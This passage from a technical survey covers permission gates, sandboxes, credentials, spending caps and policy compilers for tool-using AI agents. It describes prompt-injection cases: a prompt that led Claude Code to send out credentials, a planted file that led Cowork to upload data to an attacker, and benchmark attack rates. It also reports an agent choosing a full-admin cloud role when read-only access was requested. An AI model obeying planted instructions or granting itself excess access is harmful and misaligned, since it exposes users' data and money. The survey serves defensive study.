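File rules have a simpler version of the same problem, because two different paths can lead to the same file. Suppose a rule lets the invoice agent read anything under `/invoices`, and that folder contains a symbolic link, `/invoices/archive`, that points to `/payroll`. A gate that checks only the text of the path will let the agent read payroll files through the link, because the path starts with `/invoices`.

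A link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so the gate has to resolve the path, following any links to the real location, before comparing it with a rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives this as a lesson from Claude Cowork, its agent for general desktop work.

Claude Code checks both locations. Let p be the path that the agent requests and r(p) the real location. If A is the set of paths that the allow rules cover and D the set that the deny rules cover, the rules permit access under this condition:

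permitted(p) ⇔ p ∈ A ∧ r(p) ∈ A ∧ p ∉ D ∧ r(p) ∉ D

In the example, r(p) is in `/payroll`, which is outside A, so the allow rule doesn't apply. If another rule denied `/payroll`, Claude Code would refuse the read outright. On Windows, the check also covers junctions, the folder links that SC Media UK blamed for the loss of 48,000 files. File rules apply only to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, such as `cat`, so they don't cover a script that opens or deletes files itself.

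Another process can change a link after the gate has resolved and approved a path, so when a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it checks that the path still leads to the same place. If the tool cannot work out where a path leads, for example because the links form a loop, it refuses to open the file.

Some Windows paths name a folder on another computer, and just looking one up can send the user's Windows credentials to that computer. Claude Code normally asks for permission before its file tools read from such a path, and no allow rule can skip this request.

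Sometimes a gate cannot check the path in advance, because the tool computes it while running. Adam and colleagues also describe a tool that writes a file and sends the file's size to a metrics service, which the tool's description doesn't mention. A gate that checks the tool's `path` argument would approve both effects. They propose putting a small sandbox around each effect inside the tool, such as a single file write, and checking the effect just before it happens, when the actual path is known. An automated analysis of the tool's code then verifies that no necessary sandbox is missing. In a prototype on a real tool server, this analysis verified the sandboxes and found effects that lacked one. The approach requires tool developers to change their code, and a remote server must also prove that it is running the analyzed code.

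### Three places to enforce a limit

Suppose the company wants the invoice agent to read the accounts but never alter them, delete local records or send the accounts to outsiders. It could write rules in the agent program, put a sandbox around shell commands, or give the agent a read-only account at the database. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user, the agent, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate parties. Each of the three checks has access to different information, so each stops different actions:

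| What happens | Rules in the agent program | Sandbox around shell commands | Read-only database account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command openly deletes database records | blocks it if a deny rule matches the text | allows it if the database is reachable | refuses |
| A permitted script deletes database records | allows it | allows it if the database is reachable | refuses |
| A permitted script deletes files outside the work folder | allows it | blocks it | receives no request |
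| `send_email` sends the accounts to an outsider | can check the address | does not apply | has already allowed the agent to read them |

### Rules in the agent program

The agent program has the most information about the request, including the tool's name, the arguments and the conversation that led to the call. It can also ask the user a question, and its rules can cover every tool, even those that send emails or payments.

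Once a command starts, the program no longer controls what the command does. In most known failures of command rules, the text the gate checks differs from what the computer runs. The gate may split a command differently from the shell. A variable may change which program a name refers to, or the command may call a script whose contents the gate never examines.

Code can also run before the permission gate is active. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by waiting for the user's agreement before processing those files.

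These rules also need constant upkeep. Claude Code started checking the files that commands take as input in version 2.1.257, the files that the `tee` command writes in 2.1.269, and some forms of a command that can print secrets in 2.1.290. Users also have to write the rules correctly. In Claude Code's file rules, a path that starts with one slash is relative to the project or settings folder and an absolute path needs two slashes, but in the sandbox settings an absolute path needs only one. Claude Code also accepts a path rule for its `Write` tool but never applies it, because only `Edit` rules control where the agent can write.

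### The operating system's sandbox

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on the running process and any process it starts, so the limits hold however the command is worded. A sandboxed Python script that tries to write outside the project folder fails even if a rule allows all Python commands.

This makes it reasonable to ask for permission less often. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, although deny rules and specific ask rules still apply. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox blocked, but fewer prompts could still improve safety if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

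Limits on the running process also help when the request appears to come from the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's instructions would not have flagged this, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections could stop such an attack.

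The default settings would block only part of this attack. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read most of the machine, including common credential files, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. The network limits would still apply, but someone has to list the files and variables that commands should not read.

The network limits restrict where data goes but leave most of the data uninspected. Claude Code's proxy checks each hostname against a list and, by default, does not decrypt the traffic. An outside researcher showed how this can fail in Claude Cowork, which has to connect to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, which the agent used to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the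 list. Anthropic now regards allowing a domain as granting access to every function available there, and it has added a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token.

Many tools also run outside Claude Code's shell sandbox altogether. They include:

- the built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web
- local tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol
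- hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically, and other helper programs
- mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code
- most commands that the user types directly
- commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox, and retries that have approval to run without it

The shell sandbox would not limit the invoice agent's `send_payment` and `send_email` tools if they came from a local tool server. Similarly, a sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands doesn't stop the built-in `Read` tool from reading it, but a permission rule that denies reading the file applies to both shell commands and `Read`. To apply the same limits to the tools as to shell commands, Anthropic suggests running the whole agent program in a container or virtual machine.

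Much of the work of maintaining a sandbox comes from ordinary software that doesn't work inside it. Docker fails in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect even to an allowed host because they ignore the sandbox's proxy. Users can exclude a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. If they exclude an interpreter or a script in the project folder, the agent can write a file and run it outside the sandbox.

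Deployers also need to check what happens when the sandbox fails. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, but an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports a similar weakness in Codex on Linux and Windows, where the sandbox allowed access to paths it could not evaluate until version 0.150.0 began blocking them.

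### Narrow credentials at the remote service

A credential is a password, key or token that a service uses to identify a caller and decide what the caller may do. If the invoice agent has a read-only database account, the database rejects a deletion whether it comes from a tool call, a script or a program the script downloaded. The company sets the limit once and doesn't have to predict how the agent will phrase the request. Anthropic argues that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

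But the service usually has no access to the conversation, so it cannot compare a request with the user's instructions. An agent with a read-only account can still read every record the account covers and pass those records on through another tool. In the Cowork case, the upload looked like any other customer's request on Anthropic's servers, so the fix had to be made on the user's side.

Shared accounts also create a risk known as the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues explain that an intermediary can act with authority that the person making the request doesn't have. If the invoice agent uses the finance director's account for everyone, an intern could get it to approve a payment without having the right to do so. Separate credentials for each user and task avoid this, but someone has to create them, set their permissions and revoke them when the task ends.

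A narrow credential is useful only if the agent cannot reach a broader one. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token for each session. The token can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

Claude Code can also *mask* a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value when the command contacts an approved host. This prevents a script from copying the secret, but the script can still use the account through the proxy. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the substitution. Masking also adds settings to maintain. For example, a user can supply a pattern to mark the secret part of a credential file, but if the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays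 readable by default on Linux.

An agent with permission to create credentials can undo these limits. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that the auto mode classifier caught the mismatch. A cloud service could also have blocked the attempt if the agent's own account had lacked permission to grant that role.

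## Spending caps and other running totals

Nine payments of €1,200 to approved suppliers would all pass the invoice agent's Progent rules, even though they total €10,800 and the bookkeeper's limit is €10,000. The gate can refuse the ninth only if it has a record of the first eight.

A spending cap is the simplest gate that keeps a running total. It stores the amount spent so far and refuses any payment that would push the total over the limit. If every payment goes through the gate, the limit is the most the company can lose through payments, even if an attacker has full control of the agent. A payee list sets no such maximum, because it doesn't limit how much the agent can send to a fraudulent payee on the list.

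### Limits per payment, period, recipient and task

Suppose the company's American office also uses the invoice agent and pays in dollars. It could limit payments in four ways:

| Limit | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $500 at a time | any number of payments |
| Per period | $2,000 a day | another $2,000 the next day |
| Per recipient | $1,000 a week to each supplier | $1,000 to every supplier on the list |
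| Per task | $10,000 for this week's invoices | a new $10,000 with each new task |

Spending caps other than a per-payment limit need a running total, so their effect depends on what counts towards the total and when it resets. The payment provider Dakota lets customers cap an agent's payments to each recipient by week, by month or over the life of the permission, but it does not pool these caps across recipients. With 40 approved suppliers, a weekly cap of $1,000 each would permit up to $40,000 a week.

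Dakota's weekly limits reset at midnight on Monday, so an agent could spend a full week's allowance late on Sunday and another a few minutes later. A rolling limit, which counts the most recent seven days, prevents this. Coinbase's developer kit offers a rolling cap, but the developer has to name one asset for it because the kit can't add up amounts in different assets. A company that pays in both euros and dollars similarly needs two caps or an exchange rate.

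### The most an agent can spend

Suppose the American office sets only the $500 limit per payment, and the agent can make 20 payments an hour. Running all day, it can spend $500 × 20 × 24 = $240,000. A daily cap of $2,000 stops it after four $500 payments.

The office then adds two more agents and gives each its own $2,000 budget. Nobody has raised a limit, but the possible loss has tripled:

| Limits in place | Most they permit in a day | In a week |
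|---|---|---|
| One agent, $500 per payment | $240,000 | $1,680,000 |
| One agent, $2,000 a day | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| Three agents, $2,000 a day each | $6,000 | $42,000 |
| Three agents sharing $2,000 a day | $2,000 | $14,000 |

In general, if there are k separate totals, each with a cap of B per period, the loss L over n periods has this bound:

L ≤ k × B × n

The office chooses B deliberately, but k can grow without anyone noticing, because each new agent, recipient or task may add its own total. The company should therefore keep the total where it bears the loss, which here is the bank account that all three agents draw on. That account needs one cap covering all of them. Smaller caps for each agent still help, because they stop one faulty agent from using up the whole allowance and blocking the others' legitimate payments.

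Changing a limit can also reset the running total by accident. To change an agent's limit at Dakota, customers used to have to cancel its permission and create another, which reset the amount spent to zero. Now the spending carries over, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left if the customer raises the limit to 20,000.

### Reserve, execute, then commit or release

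A cap can fail if the gate checks the total before a payment and updates it afterwards. Suppose the agents share the $2,000 cap and have spent $1,500 when two of them each propose a $400 payment at the same moment. The gate reads $1,500 for both, finds that $1,900 is under the cap, and lets both run, which brings the total to $2,300. Twenty such payments at once would have brought the total to $9,500.

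To prevent this, the gate sets the money aside before the payment runs. Let B be the cap, S the amount spent and H the amount on hold. For a payment of amount a with the label `id`, the gate does the following:

```
reserve(id, a):                      # one indivisible step
    if id is already on record: return its earlier result
    if S + H + a > B: refuse
    H = H + a, and record id

run the payment

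if it succeeded:         H = H - a,  S = S + a     # commit
if it definitely failed: H = H - a                 # release
if nobody can tell:      keep the hold and find out
```

The gate has to compare the total and place the hold in one indivisible step, so that it can't read the total for another payment in between. Most databases can do this with a transaction. In the example, one $400 payment gets its hold, and the gate then computes 1,500 + 400 + 400 = 2,300 for the other and refuses it. This keeps S + H from ever exceeding B, however many agents run in parallel.

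Published designs don't always close this gap. In Sigdel and Baral's algorithm, the gate checks the stored budgets before the tool runs and updates them only afterwards. Any wait for a person's approval falls between the check and the update, which makes the gap longer. Zhou and Zhang point out that Muruaga's guarantee for Bounded Agents, which also tracks budgets, assumes that the gate admits calls one at a time.

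An agent that looks up its remaining budget faces the same problem, because another payment can use up the money before the agent makes its own. Dakota therefore describes its budget lookup as advisory. Dakota makes the final check when the payment arrives, and refuses the payment if it cannot establish how much the agent has already spent.

### Retries and refunds

Sometimes a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The agent receives a timeout error and tries again. If the gate and the bank treat the retry as a new payment, the supplier gets paid twice. If the gate assumes the timed-out payment failed and releases the hold, its running total is too low.

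The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries of one request. The gate and the bank both recognize the key and return the earlier result instead of acting again. Software outside the model should create the key, for example from the invoice number, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt. If a hold has a time limit and expires while the outcome is unknown, the agent can spend the same money again.

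How the gate should treat refunds depends on whether the cap limits the money sent or the money lost. If refunds restore the budget, an agent can send far more than $2,000 in a day while the net loss stays below $2,000. The gate should then credit a refund only when the money has reached the company's account, since an attacker could forge a credit note. It should also apply the credit to the day of the original payment. Otherwise, a $1,500 refund received today for a payment made last month would raise today's effective cap to $3,500. Ignoring refunds is simpler and safer, but it will sometimes block legitimate payments.

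### What the user signs under AP2

A cap in the company's own software works only if payments cannot bypass that software. Newer payment standards also let outside parties check the limits. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard from Google that working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, are continuing to develop. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

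The user authorizes purchases by signing *mandates*. If the user is present, they sign the final basket and the exact payment. If they will be away, they sign *open* mandates that set conditions, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates with the actual basket, payee and amount. The user signs on a screen that no language model controls.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include an amount range for each payment, a list of payees, a total budget, and limits on how often and how many times the agent may pay. They don't include a separate cap for each payee. A payment meets the budget condition if it and all earlier payments under the same mandate total no more than the maximum. Because each mandate has its own budget, a user with three mandates has to add up the three budgets to find the overall limit.

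AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks among several parties. The merchant compares the basket with the user's conditions. The credential provider checks the payment conditions before it releases a credential that the agent can pay with. If a card network takes part, it checks those conditions too. The merchant's payment processor then confirms that the credential is for this purchase. All of them must use deterministic code for these checks.

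If a payment breaks a condition, the party that detects the violation refuses the payment and returns a signed receipt with an error. A condition that the checker doesn't recognize also counts as broken, though the checker can then ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not settle who bears the loss.

The documentation describes the worst-case impact as "strictly bounded". For a total budget, that is true only if someone keeps an accurate total. AP2 forbids an agent from signing overlapping payments under one mandate, but a hijacked agent may sign them anyway. One suggested defence is ordinary code that checks each mandate before the agent's key can sign it. The credential provider, network and processor may reject overlapping payments, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

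AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but its example is 100.50. The budget example is 1000.00, and AP2 doesn't specify whether this is in dollars or cents. If two companies read the number differently, the limits they enforce would differ by a factor of 100.

### Card networks and the shared total

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft standard with a similar design. The user signs limits that are valid for 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent signs the final values for each purchase, which are valid for about five minutes. The payment details go to the payment network and the basket goes to the merchant. A related draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, lists budgets and recurrence among VI's payment conditions.

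Software can check the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays. Descriptions such as colour and size are only informational, so an agent that buys shoes in the wrong size may still satisfy every enforceable condition. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) announced that Mastercard would build the standard into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. Fourez also presented the signed record as a way to resolve disputes, but the draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope.

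A signature can prove that the user set a budget, but not how much of it remains. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit and the fourth takes the total over it, although the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. If the agent shops at several places, no single merchant has a record of the total spent.

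EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, published a draft framework for this problem in September and took comments until the 30th. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies involved in a payment can register and look up what the consumer authorized and the current state of that authorization. EMVCo names cumulative budgets, recurring purchases and events after the sale as cases that may need it. Nobody has to adopt the framework. Until something like it exists, a company is probably safest enforcing the total at its own bank account or card issuer, because all the payments go through there.

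### Budgets for model usage and tool calls

Running the model also costs money, and an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill even if it never makes a payment. The cost of a model call depends on the length of the reply, so the software has to reserve an estimated amount before the call. In an example from runcycles, the publisher of the Cycles budgeting protocol, the software reserves $0.005 for up to 30 seconds. The call costs $0.0042, and the remaining $0.0008 returns to the budget. To enforce a strict cap, the software has to reserve enough for the longest reply the settings permit.

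A gate can also count calls. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a call budget for each task from the user's request. Each approval works only once, and retries have to fit within the remaining budget. If the bookkeeper asks for one payment, the gate blocks an injected instruction to make a second. The count alone wouldn't stop an attacker from changing the recipient of the one permitted payment.

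Call limits can reduce runaway retries, but the evidence suggests they may also reduce task success. In Sigdel and Baral's replays, calls fell from 3.8 times the necessary number with no policy to 1.4 times under the strictest policy, while task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. The strictest policy also included argument checks and approvals, so the call limits were responsible for only part of either change. Runs that fail early also make fewer calls, with or without a limit.

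### What a cap cannot measure

A spending cap doesn't block bad payments that fit under the limit. If the American office normally spends $1,200 a day and its cap is $2,000, a thief can take $800 a day without blocking any usual payment, which comes to $24,000 over 30 days. The total loss depends on how soon someone notices, unless the permission also has an expiry date or a lifetime cap.

The cap counts only spending that reaches the gate as a payment. A shell command that starts rented servers can cost thousands of dollars without a call to `send_payment`. A small payment can also create a large obligation, as when a $10 deposit commits the company to a year-long contract.

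Many harms have no price for the gate to add to a total. If the invoice agent emails the company's accounts to a competitor, the payment total doesn't change. A limit on the number of emails or the amount of data would make some large leaks harder, but a single short file may contain every customer's bank details.

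## Where the rules come from and what goes wrong in writing them

Rules about which suppliers an agent may pay and which files it may send need more detail than a spending cap, which is only a number. A person can write these rules by hand, a model can write them for each task after reading the user's request, or a compiler (a program that translates a written policy into rules) can produce a single set that covers every task. For the invoice agent, the bookkeeper could type in the payee list, a model could turn "pay invoice 1182" into permission for one payment, or a compiler could translate the company's payment procedures into rules.

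### Rules written by people

People can use knowledge that isn't written down. In Agent Security Bench, some of the attacker's tools have names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust, but the developer who installed the tools does know.

Writing rules by hand is slow, and the resulting checks may cover only part of a policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an earlier project on a medical records agent, in which researchers wrote a policy of 88 rules and checks for 23 of them.

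Writing separate rules for every request is also impractical. An agent needs `send_email` to email Alice an update, but not to summarize unread emails. Fixed rules that allow both tasks leave `send_email` available while the agent reads text from strangers.

### Rules that a model writes for each task

In Progent's automatic mode, a language model writes rules for each task from the user's request and the list of tools. It does this before reading any outside content, so planted text can't influence these first rules.

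The request often doesn't contain enough information to finish the job, however. In the earlier example of Alice's to-do list, the agent learns what it has to do only after it opens her email. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules as the agent works:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | allow a search for Alice's email | first rules |
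| The to-do list asks for a summary on Slack | also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | widens |
| The user's Slack name is `alice` | allow Slack messages only to `alice` | narrows |
| An email says to forward the inbox to an outsider | none, or also allow `send_email` if the model falls for it | none, or widens |

The model updates the rules in two steps. It first looks at the latest tool call, without the result, and decides whether the call could require new rules. Text planted in the result therefore can't trigger an update. If the model decides an update may be necessary, it reads the result and writes the new rules, and planted text can influence it at this point.

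Progent then compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed policy. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one did not:

widening ⇔ ∃ c : c ∈ A(P′) and c ∉ A(P)

If no such call exists, Progent applies the new rules automatically. If one exists, the update needs approval. Replacing one permitted payee with another counts as widening, even though the list stays the same length, because the agent could not pay the new payee before.

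Between approvals, the permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. It holds even if an attacker completely fools the model that writes the updates. But it doesn't guarantee that the first rules were narrow enough. If those rules let the invoice agent pay anyone, the agent can keep paying anyone without another approval.

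### What the approver contributes

The guarantee also depends on who approves the widenings. Progent can approve all of them, refuse all of them, follow separate settings for each tool or ask a person. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with automatic approval of every widening, to simulate a careless user:

| Test | How Progent handled rule changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | no gate | 39.9% |
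| AgentDojo | kept the first rules and made no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | approved every widening | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | a person reviewed the first rules and every widening | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | no gate | 70.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | approved every widening | 3.9% |

The 1.0% and 3.9% figures are impressive, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to them, because the approver never refused a widening. They reflect how well the model wrote rules. Updating the rules still worked better than keeping the first ones fixed, presumably because many updates narrowed what the agent could do. Automatically refusing every widening was slightly safer than approving every one.

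The model that wrote the rules was fairly hard to manipulate. In one test, the planted text also told it to permit the attacker's tools, and every widening of the rules was approved automatically, but attack success rose only marginally. Attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% when other models wrote the rules.

For the 0% result with human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a careful, well-informed reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject any update that added a malicious address. But a bookkeeper who sees a new account number on an invoice may not know whether it is malicious.

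Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer would have little to read. The solver's comparison determines that share before the approver makes a decision. An update counts as a narrowing even if it leaves the permitted calls unchanged, so some of the other 94% may have changed nothing.

The AgentDojo runs also included some hand-written rules, which allowed harmless read-only tools in every task. The Agent Security Bench runs had none.

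### Compiling a written policy

Many companies already have written procedures for payments, refunds or access to records. NOMOS, the compiler by Yu and colleagues, turns such a document into rules before the agent starts work, in four passes:

1. *Parse.* Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records where each came from.
2. *Extract.* A language model proposes rules for each clause by picking a condition from a fixed vocabulary and naming the tools it applies to. It does this five times because its output varies.
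3. *Resolve.* Ordinary code repairs or rejects defective rules, merges duplicates and drops rules that too few of the five runs produced.
4. *Materialize.* Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The finished gate takes a few microseconds per decision and makes no model calls, whereas Progent's automatic mode needs a model during every task.

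Some NOMOS rules block a tool *while* a condition holds, such as a flight having already departed. Others block a tool *until* a condition holds, such as the customer having confirmed a change. When information about the condition is missing, a *while* rule allows the call and an *until* rule blocks it. In an earlier version, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked exactly what the policy allowed. The fixed vocabulary eliminated that error.

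The gate uses only tool results and the user's own messages as evidence, so an agent's statement that the user has approved a transfer has no effect.

### Rules that can't work

A language model can produce a rule that sounds right but can't work. An online shop's policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. A model turned this into a rule blocking every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look up the customer's identity. The agent could never have authenticated anyone, so every conversation would have stalled. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

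Yu and colleagues counted such defects among the 79 rules that the model proposed for the airline policy and the 53 for the retail policy:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | authentication blocks the identity lookup | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for harmless lookups | the customer must approve a flight status check | 5 | 0 |
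| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | an insurance condition on changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist | authentication where no tool performs it | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools and can't be narrowed | a compensation rule that also covers bookings | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 | 7 |

NOMOS finds these defects using only the proposed rule, the tools' descriptions and two small tables that a person prepares along with the vocabulary. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads. To find the authentication problem, NOMOS checks whether the rule blocks a tool that can satisfy the condition.

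Only 10 of the 79 airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules survived. Most of the others were duplicates, because the model read each policy five times, and NOMOS merged 42 airline rules and 45 retail rules. The survival counts therefore understate how well the model did. The share of rules with structural defects is more informative, at 37% for airline and 13% for retail.

The checks still made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for a separate set of proposed rules, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication, which no airline tool could perform, so it would have refused every call.

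NOMOS mostly checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two of them. If one rule blocks tool A until the agent has used tool B, and another blocks B until the agent has used A, both rules pass the check but neither tool can run.

### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

A rule can also run without errors but enforce something the policy doesn't require. For example, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

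NOMOS caught this by replaying the rule on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A rule that refuses nearly every successful use of a tool is probably wrong, and NOMOS flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of such uses.

This test misses subtler mistakes. The airline policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets customers upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked those upgrades too. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets would not have revealed it.

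### Stronger checks and their cost

Some systems go further and use a solver or prover to check whether the rules match a formal statement of what the company wants. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, do this for Cedar, an open-source permission language from Amazon Web Services. A reviewer, who can be a person or a model, approves small pieces of the policy one at a time. Software combines them into *floors*, which are requests the final rules must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what the rules may allow. If L is the set of requests in the floors and U the set within the ceilings, the final rules P have to satisfy:

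L ⊆ A(P) ⊆ U

For the invoice agent, the floor might contain payments to approved suppliers and the ceiling might exclude payments to anyone else. If the rules fail, a solver produces a specific request that they handle wrongly, and the model tries again. On 200 test policies, this method produced rules exactly equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly.

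The proof doesn't correct errors in the statement the reviewer approved. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets "band members" download an album. If the formal vocabulary records that someone is a band member but not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download it. No later check can find this mistake because the rules match the faulty vocabulary.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the policy as a Python function, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. A program verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies those conditions. The user still has to check that the conditions express the right policy. While the agent works, another model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data, and the proof doesn't cover that step. In tests on Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard and a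 model that judged compliance directly both stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard (63.3% against 40.2% for one agent model).

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, first called PCAS, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language, and can take earlier events into account. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. Mondl and colleagues, who compile policies to Cedar, use Cedar's own tools to find contradictions and a second model to judge whether the rules match the instructions.

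These methods can catch errors that NOMOS's simpler checks miss, but someone has to review the formal statement, which is probably the main burden. The computation can be cheap. Once Vatsa and colleagues had the floors and ceilings, producing a passing policy cost less than five cents on average.

### What the compiled rules prevented

NOMOS greatly reduced policy violations on τ²-bench. Yu and colleagues measured them with a separate set of hand-written rules, so the gate was not grading itself:

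| Setting | Violations among data-changing calls, no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

If one confirmation may cover several changes, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

The gated airline agent made only a third as many changes, but the share of tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That increase could be due to chance, but the share it completed on all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is harder to attribute to chance. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before and completed slightly fewer tasks, 50.2% instead of 52.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

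Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two policy requirements that the compiler had written no rule for. One limited where refunds may go, and the other banned exchanging an item for itself. Missing rules are harder to notice than bad ones because they never block anything. The compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

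The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the 10 compiled airline rules and 42.8% with 16 hand-written ones. There were only 50 different tasks, so this is weak evidence that compiled rules are better, but it suggests that compiling rules automatically need not reduce their quality much.

### Progent and NOMOS on the same banking tasks

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent's automatic mode and their own gate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent in both cases was the same 26-billion-parameter model, which also wrote Progent's rules.

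| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent failed mainly when the request didn't name the recipient's account. Twelve of its 16 failures came from two tasks: paying the bill "like last month" and paying `bill-december-2023.txt`. The other four involved refunds to someone in the transaction history. A model that reads only the request can't write a rule limiting the payment to the right account, because the request doesn't contain the account number. The rule could therefore allow a payment to an account number planted by an attacker.

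However the user phrased the request, NOMOS let the agent pay only recipients that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. This rule blocked every attempted payment to the attacker. It also blocked the legitimate payment for the December bill, because that account number appeared only in the bill, so the agent could not complete that task.

The rule also let through the unrequested payments to existing payees mentioned earlier, which occurred in 8 of 288 attacked runs and totaled $710. In most of these cases, the attacker had asked for a transfer containing the account number of the user's recent dinner companion, and the agent paid the companion instead. A second rule allowed only changes the user had requested, but it counted any payment to a known payee as requested.

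The amounts can be much larger. A different agent model sent a total of $41,250 to known payees in 11 of 140 attacked runs. Of that, $40,000 went out as four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

The comparison has a clear conflict of interest, because NOMOS's creators ran it and their compiler and gate are proprietary. NOMOS also had more information. AgentDojo has no written banking policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after it interfered with ordinary tasks. Progent had only the user's request, and it ran without hand-written rules because its public code includes none. The results therefore partly measure the value of having a policy at all. With only 16 different banking tasks, the difference in benign utility between the two gates could be chance. The explanation for Progent's failures is more convincing than the exact size of the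 gap, because it follows from the information available to the rule-writing model.

### The cost in refused work

Blocking attacks with a rule about who chose the recipient works well when users name their recipients. It works badly when the agent's job is to find them. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of AgentDojo's other settings and found a very large range in the cost:

| Setting | Attack success rate, no gate → NOMOS | Benign utility, no gate → NOMOS |
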